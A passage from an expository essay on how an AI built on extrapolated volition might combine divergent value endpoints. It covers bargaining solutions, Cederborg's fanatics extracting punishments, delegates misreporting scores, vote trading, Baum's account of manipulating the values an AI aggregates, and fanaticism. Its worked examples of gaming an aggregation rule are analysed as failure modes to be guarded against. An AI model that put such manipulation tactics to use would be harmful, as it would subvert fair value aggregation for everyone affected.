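2. No available deal now gives the parties more than 2 points in total. If one did, they could mix a small chance of it into the deal worth 1 to each, and the product would rise above 1.
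3. Add options until the parties are in the same position and 2 is still the highest possible total. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, each party gets 1.
4. Take the added options away again. The deal worth 1 to each is still available, so by contraction independence the parties keep it.

The formula is attractive for extrapolation because it is scale-invariant, so the designers don't need a common unit for the endpoints' scores. Tripling all of one endpoint's scores multiplies every option's product by the same constant, which leaves the winner unchanged.

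### Two rival solutions

Suppose two endpoints each get 0 if they reach no deal. They can choose P, worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second; Q, worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second; or R, worth 7.5 to each. With equal weights, Nash's rule selects R. If option T is added, worth 10 to the first and 7 to the second, Nash's rule selects T instead. The second endpoint then drops from 7.5 to 7, even though every earlier deal is still available.

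*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a solution that avoids this. It gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get from any deal the others would accept. In the example, it chooses T with probability 77 percent and Q with probability 23 percent. This is worth 7.7 to each endpoint, so both benefit from the new option. Instead of contraction independence, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a monotonicity condition, which requires that new options not hurt a party if they leave the other parties' largest possible gains unchanged.

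The egalitarian solution, which Kalai published in 1977, gives all parties the same gain in points. It has an even stronger property: no party ever loses when the set of possible deals grows. But as Kıbrıs points out, it treats one party's points as comparable with another's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't require this.

With three or more parties, making the fractions or gains exactly equal may require wasting points. Both rules then make the lowest fraction or gain as large as possible.

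The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also give an endpoint less if it is more averse to risk, even when its ranking of the options is the same. In Kıbrıs's example, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates the tariff on its imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both sides' scores change in proportion to the tariff, both solutions set it at 0.5. If the country's score is instead the square root of the tariff, the country ranks the tariffs the same way but is more averse to risk. The Nash solution then sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at 0.38.

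### The laboratory

Suppose the three groups of runs will hold a random ballot if they reach no deal. In the close-second version, this ballot is worth 5.7 points to group 1, 4.7 to group 2 and 2.7 to group 3. Choosing B for certain would raise these scores by 0.3, 1.3 and 7.3. If the AI instead chooses A with probability *a* and B otherwise, the weighted Nash product is

(0.3 + 4*a*)^0.45 × (1.3 − 6*a*)^0.35 × (7.3 − 10*a*)^0.20

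The product is highest when *a* is about 0.08, so the Nash solution is a lottery with a 92 percent chance of B and an 8 percent chance of A. Any chance of C would lower the product. Group 1 gets some chance of its favourite because it gains so little from B.

The next table compares the three solutions. In the last column, group 1's scores are three times as large, which does not change the values they express.

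| Solution | Chance of B | Chance of A | Chance of A with group 1's scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | 91.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 91.8% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Egalitarian | 90.0% | 10.0% | 2.2% |

In the distant-second version, the groups have no deal to make, so all three solutions leave the random ballot in place.

The weights count twice in the weighted Nash result, because they determine both the random ballot and the exponents. With equal exponents, A's chance in the close-second version would fall from about 8 percent to 5.5 percent. Designers who start from a random ballot could reasonably use either weighted or equal exponents.

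### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the weighted Nash formula to moral theories, with credences as the exponents. Splitting a theory's credence between two identical copies doesn't change the result, because *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.5. The formula also favours compromises. Suppose two theories score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the no-deal outcome scores 0 on both. The formula selects the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 percent.

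Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises more and more slowly, an extra point counts for more at an endpoint that has gained little. This is why the Nash solution favours compromise, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt came to regard as a weakness. In their example, James is dividing a charity budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. He is unsure between two theories, each strongly favouring a different cause and valuing spending on that cause in proportion to the amount. If James maximises expected choiceworthiness, he will normally give everything to one cause. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the Nash solution splits the budget in proportion to his credences, as many people in his position would like to do.

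But under the formula, a lottery that sends the whole budget to one cause, with probabilities equal to the credences, is just as good as splitting the budget, because both theories expect the same score either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be equally happy to draw lots, so the formula probably doesn't capture why those people want to split it.

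In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their reasons included this indifference between splitting and drawing lots, and the fact that the result depends on whether theories bargain over decisions separately or together. In the 2024 journal version, they considered it an open question whether bargaining or a version of expected choiceworthiness that equalises the spread of scores was better.

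### Where should bargaining start?

Because endpoints bargain only metaphorically, the designers have to choose the disagreement point, and several choices seem natural.

One fallback is to give each endpoint the score of its worst available option, but then an option with no chance of being chosen can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards grants and is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The table shows how the two theories score four proposals.

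| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the two theories' worst scores are 10 and 0. With equal credences, the Nash solution is to fund the eradication programme, whose product is 5 × 9 = 45, compared with 0 × 10 = 0 for cash. Adding the rat experiment lowers the first theory's worst score to −50. Cash then wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585, even though both theories prefer cash to the rat experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option or lottery beats according to every theory. This excludes the rat experiment and makes the eradication programme the solution again.

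Another natural starting point is the status quo. If the laboratory would stand idle without a deal, and every group scores that at 0, the weighted Nash solution chooses B for certain in the close-second version. In the distant-second version, it gives A a chance of about 43 percent, B 16 percent and C 40 percent. But starting from the status quo protects whichever endpoint it already favours. If the laboratory already works on A, group 1 gets its full 10 points without a deal and will refuse any change.

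A third possibility is to give each endpoint a share of the resources, to be used as that endpoint recommends. Plant (2022) developed this idea as "internal bargaining" in *Wheeling and dealing*. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) works it out in detail, treating each theory as if it had property rights in a share of the decision-maker's resources. Suppose Jane is unsure between a theory that favours giving her fortune to deworming programmes abroad and one that favours soup kitchens at home. She splits the money in proportion to her credences, because no deal would be better for both theories than that split.

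Bargaining departs from this split only when the result is better according to both theories. Suppose Jane is instead equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is wrong. If she splits her money between the theories, half pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the result as 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* for the first theory and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* for the second. The split scores 0 on both theories, while spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 on both. The Nash solution therefore gives everything to malaria nets, even though neither theory ranks them as the best use of the money.

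When a choice can't be divided, like the laboratory's, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its credence, which amounts to a random ballot. In their example, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two mineshafts that are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On a theory where all the animals matter equally, an even lottery is worth 15 and blocking neither shaft is worth 18. On a theory where a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe, the values are 7.5 and 9, so both theories agree to block neither.

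When the theories have no such deal to make, Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether the decision-maker should actually hold the lottery. If she does, someone with 10 percent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers would have to push him one time in ten. One of the three finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer the alternative of simply taking the action most likely to win the lottery. In the distant-second version of the laboratory case, this would mean choosing A, as plurality does.

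Finally, the parties could choose the disagreement point themselves by making threats. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) extended his theory to this case. Suppose two parties with equal weights can divide 10 points, and both get 0 without a deal. Each then gets 5. Now suppose the first can threaten an action that would cost it 1 point and cost the other 3. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3), leaving 14 points to gain from a deal. Each party gains 7, so the first ends up with 6 and the second with 4. The first party benefits from being able to do harm, even though it never carries out the threat. If extrapolation runs bargained this way, the result would favor the values best able to threaten harm, and it is hard to see why that ability should affect what an AI pursues.

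### When a few want the others to suffer

According to Arbital, one advantage of the parliament is that a small group can concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. Someone who cares about animals can protect them without taking control of the extrapolation, because few other people would gain much by hurting animals. Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that a small group that wants to be cruel can use the same mechanism.

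He assumes every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and that the delegates vote once on which successor the AI should build. A tiny number of people are fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They sincerely value this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. The delegates all believe a random ballot will decide the vote, so the fanatics' delegates vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless someone offers them something better.

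The heretics' delegates therefore propose a lesser punishment. The fanatics accept because they prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the worst one. Most of the heretics accept too, because even a tiny chance of the worst punishment is worse than the lesser one. So nearly everyone votes for their own punishment. The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily cruel, provided the AI can think of something far worse. A later review of the post on LessWrong pointed out that the problem could arise without such extremes, even among five people if one of them is a sadist.

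Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. In his version, fanatics make up 1 percent of the population, and a hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 to them and an empty future is worth 0, a random ballot is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

The others would therefore rather accept a future worth nothing than risk the ballot. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start negotiations from a random ballot. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

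The calculation shows what the others would accept, but the outcome depends on the bargaining rule. If the fanatics could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they could get the empty future. The weighted Nash solution gives them less. Suppose they score heaven for the others at 0, the empty future at 0.5 and hell at 1. The ballot is then worth 0.01 to them, and the Nash solution is a 3 percent chance of the empty future and a 97 percent chance of heaven for the others.

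This protection weakens as hell gets worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out when a low-weight endpoint wins completely. Suppose endpoint 1 has most of the weight and prefers *x*, while endpoint 2 prefers *y*. The Nash solution then picks *y* over *x*, or any mixture of them, if

*w*₂ / *w*₁ > [(*s*₁(*x*) − *s*₁(*y*)) / (*s*₁(*y*) − *d*₁)] × [(*s*₂(*y*) − *d*₂) / (*s*₂(*y*) − *s*₂(*x*))]

The right-hand side is small when failure would be far worse than *y* for endpoint 1, that is, when *d*₁ is far below *s*₁(*y*). If *x* is heaven and *y* is the empty future, the condition holds once hell is about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good, and the fanatics then get the empty future for certain.

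If hell is a million times as bad, the random ballot is worth about −10,000 to the others. If the options also include a punishment that they score at −10 and the fanatics at 0.75, the Nash solution selects it with certainty. Compared with a loss of 10,000, the difference between the others' favourite outcome, at 1, and the punishment, at −10, is too small to matter much. This is why Cederborg said that the rule treats the heretics as almost indifferent between the two.

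Scale invariance does not prevent this. It stops an endpoint from gaining influence by multiplying all its own scores, but the fanatics' influence comes from how bad hell is on the others' scales. Adding up scores has the same weakness. If designers give every endpoint's scores the same range and then add them up, the empty future wins once hell is about 200 times as bad as heaven is good.

### Possible remedies

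The most obvious response is to change the disagreement point. The table shows the results for Yudkowsky's numbers, with the fanatics' scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| If bargaining fails | Score for the other 99% | Score for the fanatics | Weighted Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | −0.01 | 0.01 | 97% heaven, 3% empty future |
| Each side uses its share of resources | −0.01 | 0.01 | 97% heaven, 3% empty future |
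| Each side gets its worst outcome | −100 | 0 | Empty future |
| The future stays empty | 0 | 0.5 | Empty future |

If the fallback is to divide up the resources, the result is the same as with the ballot, provided 1 percent of the resources can produce 1 percent of a hell. Using the worst outcomes as the fallback makes matters worse, and leaving out options that are worse for everyone doesn't help, because hell is the fanatics' favourite. Using an empty future removes the danger of hell but gives the fanatics a veto, which they use because they prefer an empty future to heaven for heretics. The others might win them over by offering something else, but with only three options there is nothing else to offer.

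Cederborg proposes a different remedy. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would then have no influence. Even if the fanatics' favourite remaining future was worth nothing to the others, the random ballot would be worth 0.99 to them, so they would have no reason to accept a punishment. Cederborg also argues that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to individuals, since each person has almost no influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Dropping the random ballot wouldn't fix this, because a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

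This is the most promising remedy, because it removes the fanatics' leverage instead of reducing it. But it requires the designers to decide what counts as concern for someone's well-being. Many persecutors have sincerely believed that punishment would save their victims' souls. Extrapolation might correct that belief, but the designers can't be sure. The rule would also have to cover people who don't exist yet, because a wish to create new people and torture them isn't about anyone now alive. The rule offers less help when the endpoints are versions of one person. If 99 versions of Fred want him to be happy and one wants him to suffer for his sins, all of them have preferences about the same Fred, and the rule doesn't determine whose approval counts.

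Other researchers have looked for bargaining solutions that don't reward threats. Under Alex Appel's "ROSE value", giving each party a button that destroys some of the other's points doesn't change their final scores. One objection is that ignoring threats can also deny people a fair return on work they have already done. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Refusing to sell would gain him nothing except leverage, so the ROSE value sets the price at about a cent, which doesn't cover his costs. He can protect himself by agreeing on a price before he bakes. Some conditional threats also remain a problem for the ROSE value.

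Resistance to threats would be useful if endpoints bargained strategically, but it doesn't answer Cederborg's objection, because his fanatics make no threats and would carry out the punishment for its own sake. To stop them, the designers have to exclude some preferences or outcomes before bargaining begins. If endpoints are evidence about what a person values, the designers can discard a run that ends in a wish for torture as a probable malfunction. But if endpoints are claims, discarding one denies a party representation, so the designers need a moral reason, such as the harm that granting the claim would do to others.

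## Can delegates gain by misreporting or trading votes?

The fanatics in Cederborg's example gain without deceiving anyone. Delegates might also gain by misstating what their endpoints value. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards this. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement of the theorem. If voters submit rankings and the rule picks one winner without using chance, then at least one of these is true:

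- Some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.
- One voter always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Borda falls under the first heading. Suppose again that 60 runs rank the options A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows the points per run with honest rankings and with two misreports.

| Reported by the 60 | Reported by the 40 | A | B | C | Winner |
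|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.40 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.40 | C |

The 60 can get their favourite by pretending to rank B last, though only 21 of them need to lie. If all 60 do, the 40 can respond by putting C first, since they prefer C to A, and the 60 then get the option they like least.

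The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking. If the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is in either direction from their favourite, then choosing the median voter's favourite leaves no voter able to gain by lying. In the original laboratory example, this rule chooses B. Group 1 is at the A end of the line, so a lie could only move the median towards C, which group 1 likes least.

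### Lotteries that give no reason to lie

Gibbard's 1977 paper examines voting rules that use chance. It calls such a rule strategy-proof if no voter can raise her expected score by submitting a false ranking, whatever scores underlie her true ranking. The random ballot, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, is strategy-proof. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so she should put her true favourite first, and the order of the rest makes no difference.

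Another strategy-proof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the laboratory, B would win two thirds of the time and C one third. But this rule can pick an option that every run ranks below another. If every run ranked x first, y second and z third, and the rule drew y and z, it would choose y.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules that allow only two options to win. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never pick one that everyone ranks below another, the only strategy-proof lotteries are mixtures of dictatorships. The random ballot is the mixture in which each voter has an equal chance of being the dictator. Gibbard considered all strategy-proof lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

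These results assume rankings without ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when voters can rank options equally, no extension of the random ballot is both efficient and strategy-proof. This matters for extrapolation because endpoints may well rank near-identical plans equally.

Another of Gibbard's corollaries matters most for a moral parliament. If a strategy-proof rule for at least three options never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the rule is an ordinary dictatorship. The random ballot fails this requirement in the close-second version of the laboratory example, where all three groups would rather have B for certain. Bargaining is meant to find such improvements, so it again gives delegates a reason to lie.

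Gibbard's proof covers only ranked ballots, but delegates can also gain by misreporting scores. Suppose the AI applies the weighted Nash formula to the scores delegates report, with the random ballot as the fallback. Groups 1 and 2 both truly score B at 6, but either could report 4.9 to make B look less acceptable.

| Who reports 4.9 for B | Result | True score for group 1 | True score for group 2 |
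|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92% B, 8% A | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Group 1 | 83% B, 17% A | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Group 2 | 99% B, 1% A | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Both | No deal, so a random ballot | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Each group gains by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie, the formula produces no deal and both do worse than if they had been honest.

### Delegates without motives

If the AI works out the endpoints itself, a delegate may be just a function that returns an endpoint's scores. It has no aims of its own, so it has nothing to gain by misreporting them. Newberry and Ord suggest that a moral parliament can avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem by stipulating that its imagined delegates do not misrepresent their preferences. The designers could then use Borda or a weighted sum without worrying about strategic voting.

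This answer works for any rule that the AI can calculate directly from the scores, including the Nash formula. It doesn't work if the designers want the delegates to find deals themselves, because good negotiators choose what to reveal and how to vote based on what they can gain. Delegates could still vote tactically even if they could all see each other's true scores.

### Ethical theories that learn to vote

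Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested both kinds of delegate on versions of the trolley problem. A program moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads for a group of one to ten people. The program can flip a switch to send the trolley towards someone else, and in some versions it can push a large man onto the tracks. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology counts only harm the program causes by acting.

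In the first method, "Nash voting", each theory has its own learning program, which tries to maximise that theory's score. Each learner gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its votes count in proportion to the credence in its theory. In the second method, "variance voting", each learner's votes are fixed as its theory's actual scores, rescaled to equal variance over the situations the program may meet, so the learner cannot choose how to vote.

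Under Nash voting with a single decision, each learner always spent its whole budget of votes, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When the program faced two trolley problems in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the learners saved votes when little was at stake in the first, so the stakes began to affect the result.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one version, the switch sends the trolley towards two people:

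| Theory | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −(number on the track) |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is a reasonable compromise when the credences are close and many people are on the track. The program almost never chose it under Nash voting, because the learner representing the theory with more credence could impose its preferred option. It flipped the switch more often when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face, so part of the problem was that they could predict their opponent too well. Under variance voting, the program chose the compromise and its choices depended on the stakes in every version.

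Variance voting was sensitive to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would recommend it, but adding it often changed the decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing. If we reduce the task to one choice with five people on the track, and average the variance over groups of one to ten, flipping the switch requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 57 percent without the doomsday action and 89 percent with it. The −300 makes the utilitarian scores much more spread out, so rescaling shrinks the difference between one death and five. Nash voting did not have this problem.

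A delegate might also gain by splitting in two. Suppose each delegate's budget is proportional to the credence in its theory, and casting *v* votes uses up *v*² of the budget. With 60 percent credence, the utilitarian delegate can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, more than the deontological delegate's √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if the deontological delegate splits into two with 20 percent each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

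The experiments clearly show these defects but provide little evidence of how common they would be. They used two theories with hand-written scores and one training run per variant, and training under Nash voting was often unstable. Nash voting also has no way to make deals, so it isn't a fair test of a moral parliament. Ecoffet and Lehman also worried, but did not test, that a learner might steer the program into situations that force its opponent to use up its votes.

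Researchers have recently trained voting rules to resist manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a 2026 system by Li, Shah and Giusti in which an attacker alters votes during training and a neural network learns to limit the damage. Such training can make successful lies rarer, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to any learned rule that does not use chance. It is also hard to check how well the training has worked. In similar research on auctions, developers search for the most profitable lie and penalise the system for it. If the search misses that lie, the system seems safer than it is.

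### Trading votes

Delegates can also gain without hiding anything, by trading votes, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose three endpoints each have a third of the seats, and a motion needs a majority to pass. Endpoint 1 proposes a motion worth 5 to itself and −1 to each of the others. Endpoint 2 proposes another, also worth 5 to itself and −1 to each of the others. If every delegate votes sincerely, both motions fail and each endpoint gets 0. If endpoints 1 and 2 support each other's motions, both pass. Endpoints 1 and 2 then get 5 − 1 = 4 each, and endpoint 3 loses 2.

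In 1973 the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that a series of such trades can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. Suppose there are six motions. Each endpoint proposes two, and each motion is worth 3 to its proposer and −2 to each of the others. Every pair of endpoints makes one trade, in which each supports one of the other's motions. A trade gives both traders 3 − 2 = 1 and costs the third endpoint 4. After three trades, all six motions pass, and each endpoint has

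2 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −2

Without trades, all six motions would have failed and everyone would have had 0. But each pair gains 1 by trading, whatever the other pairs do, so no pair has a reason to stop.

The same thing happens if the delegates expect a random ballot on each motion. Each trade then raises the chance of passing from one third to two thirds for each of two motions, which still helps the traders. But the three trades together lower everyone's expected score from −0.67 to −1.33.

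A pair still gains from its own trade even if it can foresee the others, so full information does not solve the problem. Binding deals between pairs can make matters worse by making the trades more reliable. A single vote on all six motions helps, because the delegates can then compare passing everything with rejecting everything, and they all prefer to reject everything. But a majority could still choose a package that helps only two endpoints, such as one motion from each of endpoints 1 and 2. Endpoint 3 could then offer endpoint 2 a better package, and new majorities could keep replacing one package with another in a repeating cycle.

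A binding agreement on the whole package, requiring every endpoint's consent, prevents the bad result. If the fallback is a random ballot on each motion, each endpoint expects −0.67 without a deal and gets 0 if they agree to reject all six. No other package could be better for every endpoint than rejecting all six, because each motion's losses total 4 and its gains only 3. Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament that makes decisions separately can end up with a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. A single vote on everything would avoid this, but they doubt anyone could work out its result in practice.

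### People who expect their values to count

Even if the delegates are honest, living people could influence what the delegates represent. In reward learning, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, annotators can already have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because standard training combines their judgments much as Borda does. An annotator who wants one answer to win could mark down its closest rival, as the 60 runs did with B.

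*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines the wider problem of manipulating any AI that follows a society's combined values, including one based on coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI needs a rule for whose values count, a way to measure those values and a way to combine them. People can try to bias the AI's designers, or they can change the population or what its members value without changing the design.

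Extrapolation gives some protection against attempts to change the measured values. Lying in a survey is pointless if the AI reads people's values from their brains, and the effects of propaganda may disappear once the extrapolated person learns the facts. Baum accepts that coherent extrapolated volition may escape some manipulation that affects present values, but thinks it may face other kinds. If the AI relied on letters and other records, people could forge them. And if the starting point affects where reflection ends, a movement could gain by raising children in its creed, even if each child's values were later extrapolated perfectly.

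Extrapolating people's values does not stop anyone from changing whose values count. Baum imagines one country that spends its resources on AI and another that spends them on weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder makes such an attack less likely, but fears that a state could consider a very powerful AI worth it. A less violent method would be to make many copies of a software mind, if the AI counted such minds as people.

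Designers could remove much of the incentive by counting only people alive on a date before anyone knew of the plan, and using the values they held then. But this would exclude everyone born later, and it would not undo the effects of earlier violence. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would probably make up a much larger share of humanity if not for genocide, and that they tend to give more weight to non-human life and future generations.

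Another problem is that some influence is good. Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics, which he considers valuable. The designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't take it from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers allow. Asking the extrapolated people wouldn't solve this either, since someone raised in a closed sect might approve of her upbringing even after long reflection. Baum suggests, among other options, an AI that mainly maximises total well-being and follows people's values only where doing so would reduce well-being slightly or not at all. That would limit what manipulators could gain, but the designers would have to impose their own moral theory.

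## How much power does a rare or extreme endpoint get?

A small group can also gain great influence without manipulating anyone. Suppose only one run in a hundred reaches a certain endpoint, but the stakes are far higher under that endpoint's values than under the others. Some rules would let that endpoint control the decision. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this fanaticism.

Fanaticism here describes how a rule responds to an endpoint's scores, whatever the endpoint favours. Cederborg's fanatics wanted other people to suffer, but an endpoint could also take control because it favours an enormous number of happy lives. A rare endpoint can decide the outcome even without fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a robot whose two main theories have equal weight and opposite preferences between two rooms. A third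 theory with 1 percent of the weight decides between the rooms, which they consider reasonable because it only breaks a tie.

They call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total weight of at most *k* that determine the ranking regardless of the rest. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs any worldly sacrifice.

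### A 1 percent endpoint under each rule

Suppose the laboratory gains a fourth option, D, which is research into keeping minds running forever. For simplicity, 99 of the 100 runs end in the same values and score A, B, C and D at 10, 6, 2 and 0. The last run scores D at 1,000,000, because of all the happy lives that might follow, and everything else at 0.

The table includes two rules that Szabo and colleagues propose. The highest median rule picks the option whose middle score is highest, counting each score in proportion to its endpoint's weight. The trimmed mean drops each option's highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of the weight at each end (here 10 percent), and averages the rest.

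| Rule | A | D | Result | If the last run scores D as infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 9.9 | 10,000 | D | D, unless another endpoint has an opposing infinite score |
| Plurality | 99% | 1% | A | A |
| Pairwise majority | 99 votes | 1 vote | A | A |
| Borda | 2.97 | 0.03 | A | A |
| Random ballot | 99% chance | 1% chance | Lottery | Same lottery |
| Range normalisation | 0.99 | 0.01 | A | Undefined |
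| Variance normalisation | 2.58 | 0.02 | A | Undefined |
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 0 | A | A |
| Highest median | 10 | 0 | A | A |
| Weighted Nash, starting from each side's worst option | 99% chance | 1% chance | Lottery | Undefined |

Only the weighted sum chooses D outright. Szabo and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is Pascalian, because a large enough gap between scores can make up for any weight, however small. Maximin is also Pascalian, because it ignores weights. Here it produces a tie, since every option's lowest score is 0. But if the rare endpoint scored A, B and C at −1,000,000 and D at 0, maximin would choose D.

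In their example, a robot in a burning building has time for only one room. Someone has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 percent chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Utilitarianism has 99 percent of the weight and scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory with a very strong duty to save anyone in immediate danger has the other 1 percent and scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. The trimmed mean and the highest median both send it left.

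Under either kind of normalisation, the result would be the same if the last run scored D at 10 instead of 1,000,000. But variance normalisation gives a single-minded endpoint more power as the list of options grows, because each extra option that it scores at 0 reduces the spread of its scores. With *n* options, D's total is about 0.01 × √*n*. If the other 99 runs spread their scores evenly from 0 to 10, A's total stays at about 3.43, and D wins once there are roughly 118,000 options. An AI comparing detailed plans could easily have that many. Under range normalisation, D's total stays at 0.01 however long the list is.

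In bargaining, the result again depends on the disagreement point. If the laboratory would continue with A without a deal, D has no chance of being chosen. If failure to agree is instead worth 0 to the rare endpoint and less than 0 to the others, each point below 0 adds 0.1 percentage points to D's chance under the weighted Nash solution. D's chance is 11 percent when failure is worth −100 to the others, and D is certain when it is worth −990 or less.

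### Infinite and absolute priorities

Some endpoints may give one thing absolute priority. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at +9.99, and 1 percent in a theory on which lying is always wrong. If this theory scores the lie at minus infinity, the credence-weighted sum is also minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die.

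Doug should also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten die, so both options score minus infinity. In practice, every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its weighted sum is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues say this "simply breaks" expected choiceworthiness.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that it might be irrational to give absolutist theories more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues consider that overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views. The suggestion fits extrapolation even less well, because an endpoint's weight may come from counting runs. If one run in a hundred ends in absolutism, then absolutism gets a weight of 1 percent, however implausible the designers find it.

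One could instead choose the option whose chance of an infinitely good result most exceeds its chance of an infinitely bad one. Or one could use surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is less than the whole. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that both methods restore an answer, but the theories that assign infinite value still determine it.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two other solutions. The first is to treat an absolutist theory as a ranking only and apply Borda. This works, as do the other rules that use only rankings, but it discards whatever the theory implies about how much better one option is than another. The second is to match utilitarianism and absolutism on how bad a lie is, instead of on how good it is to save a life, which makes saving the ten lives enormously important. In their figures, lying then scores +99 for utilitarianism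 and −1 for absolutism, on the scale that takes priority. Doug could split his credence between the two ways of matching, and he should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. The result is sensible, but it depends on how he divides his credence between the two scales, which neither theory can determine.

Normalisation and the Nash formula are undefined with infinite scores because they would require dividing by infinity or comparing infinite products. Designers could instead use the result that holds as finite scores grow without limit, which is the same as the result for 1,000,000. But if one scale covers all decisions, an absolutist endpoint that also values saving lives would then lose its influence over decisions where no one has to lie, because the weight it gives to lives shrinks to nothing relative to the weight it gives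 to lying.

### Is fanaticism a mistake?

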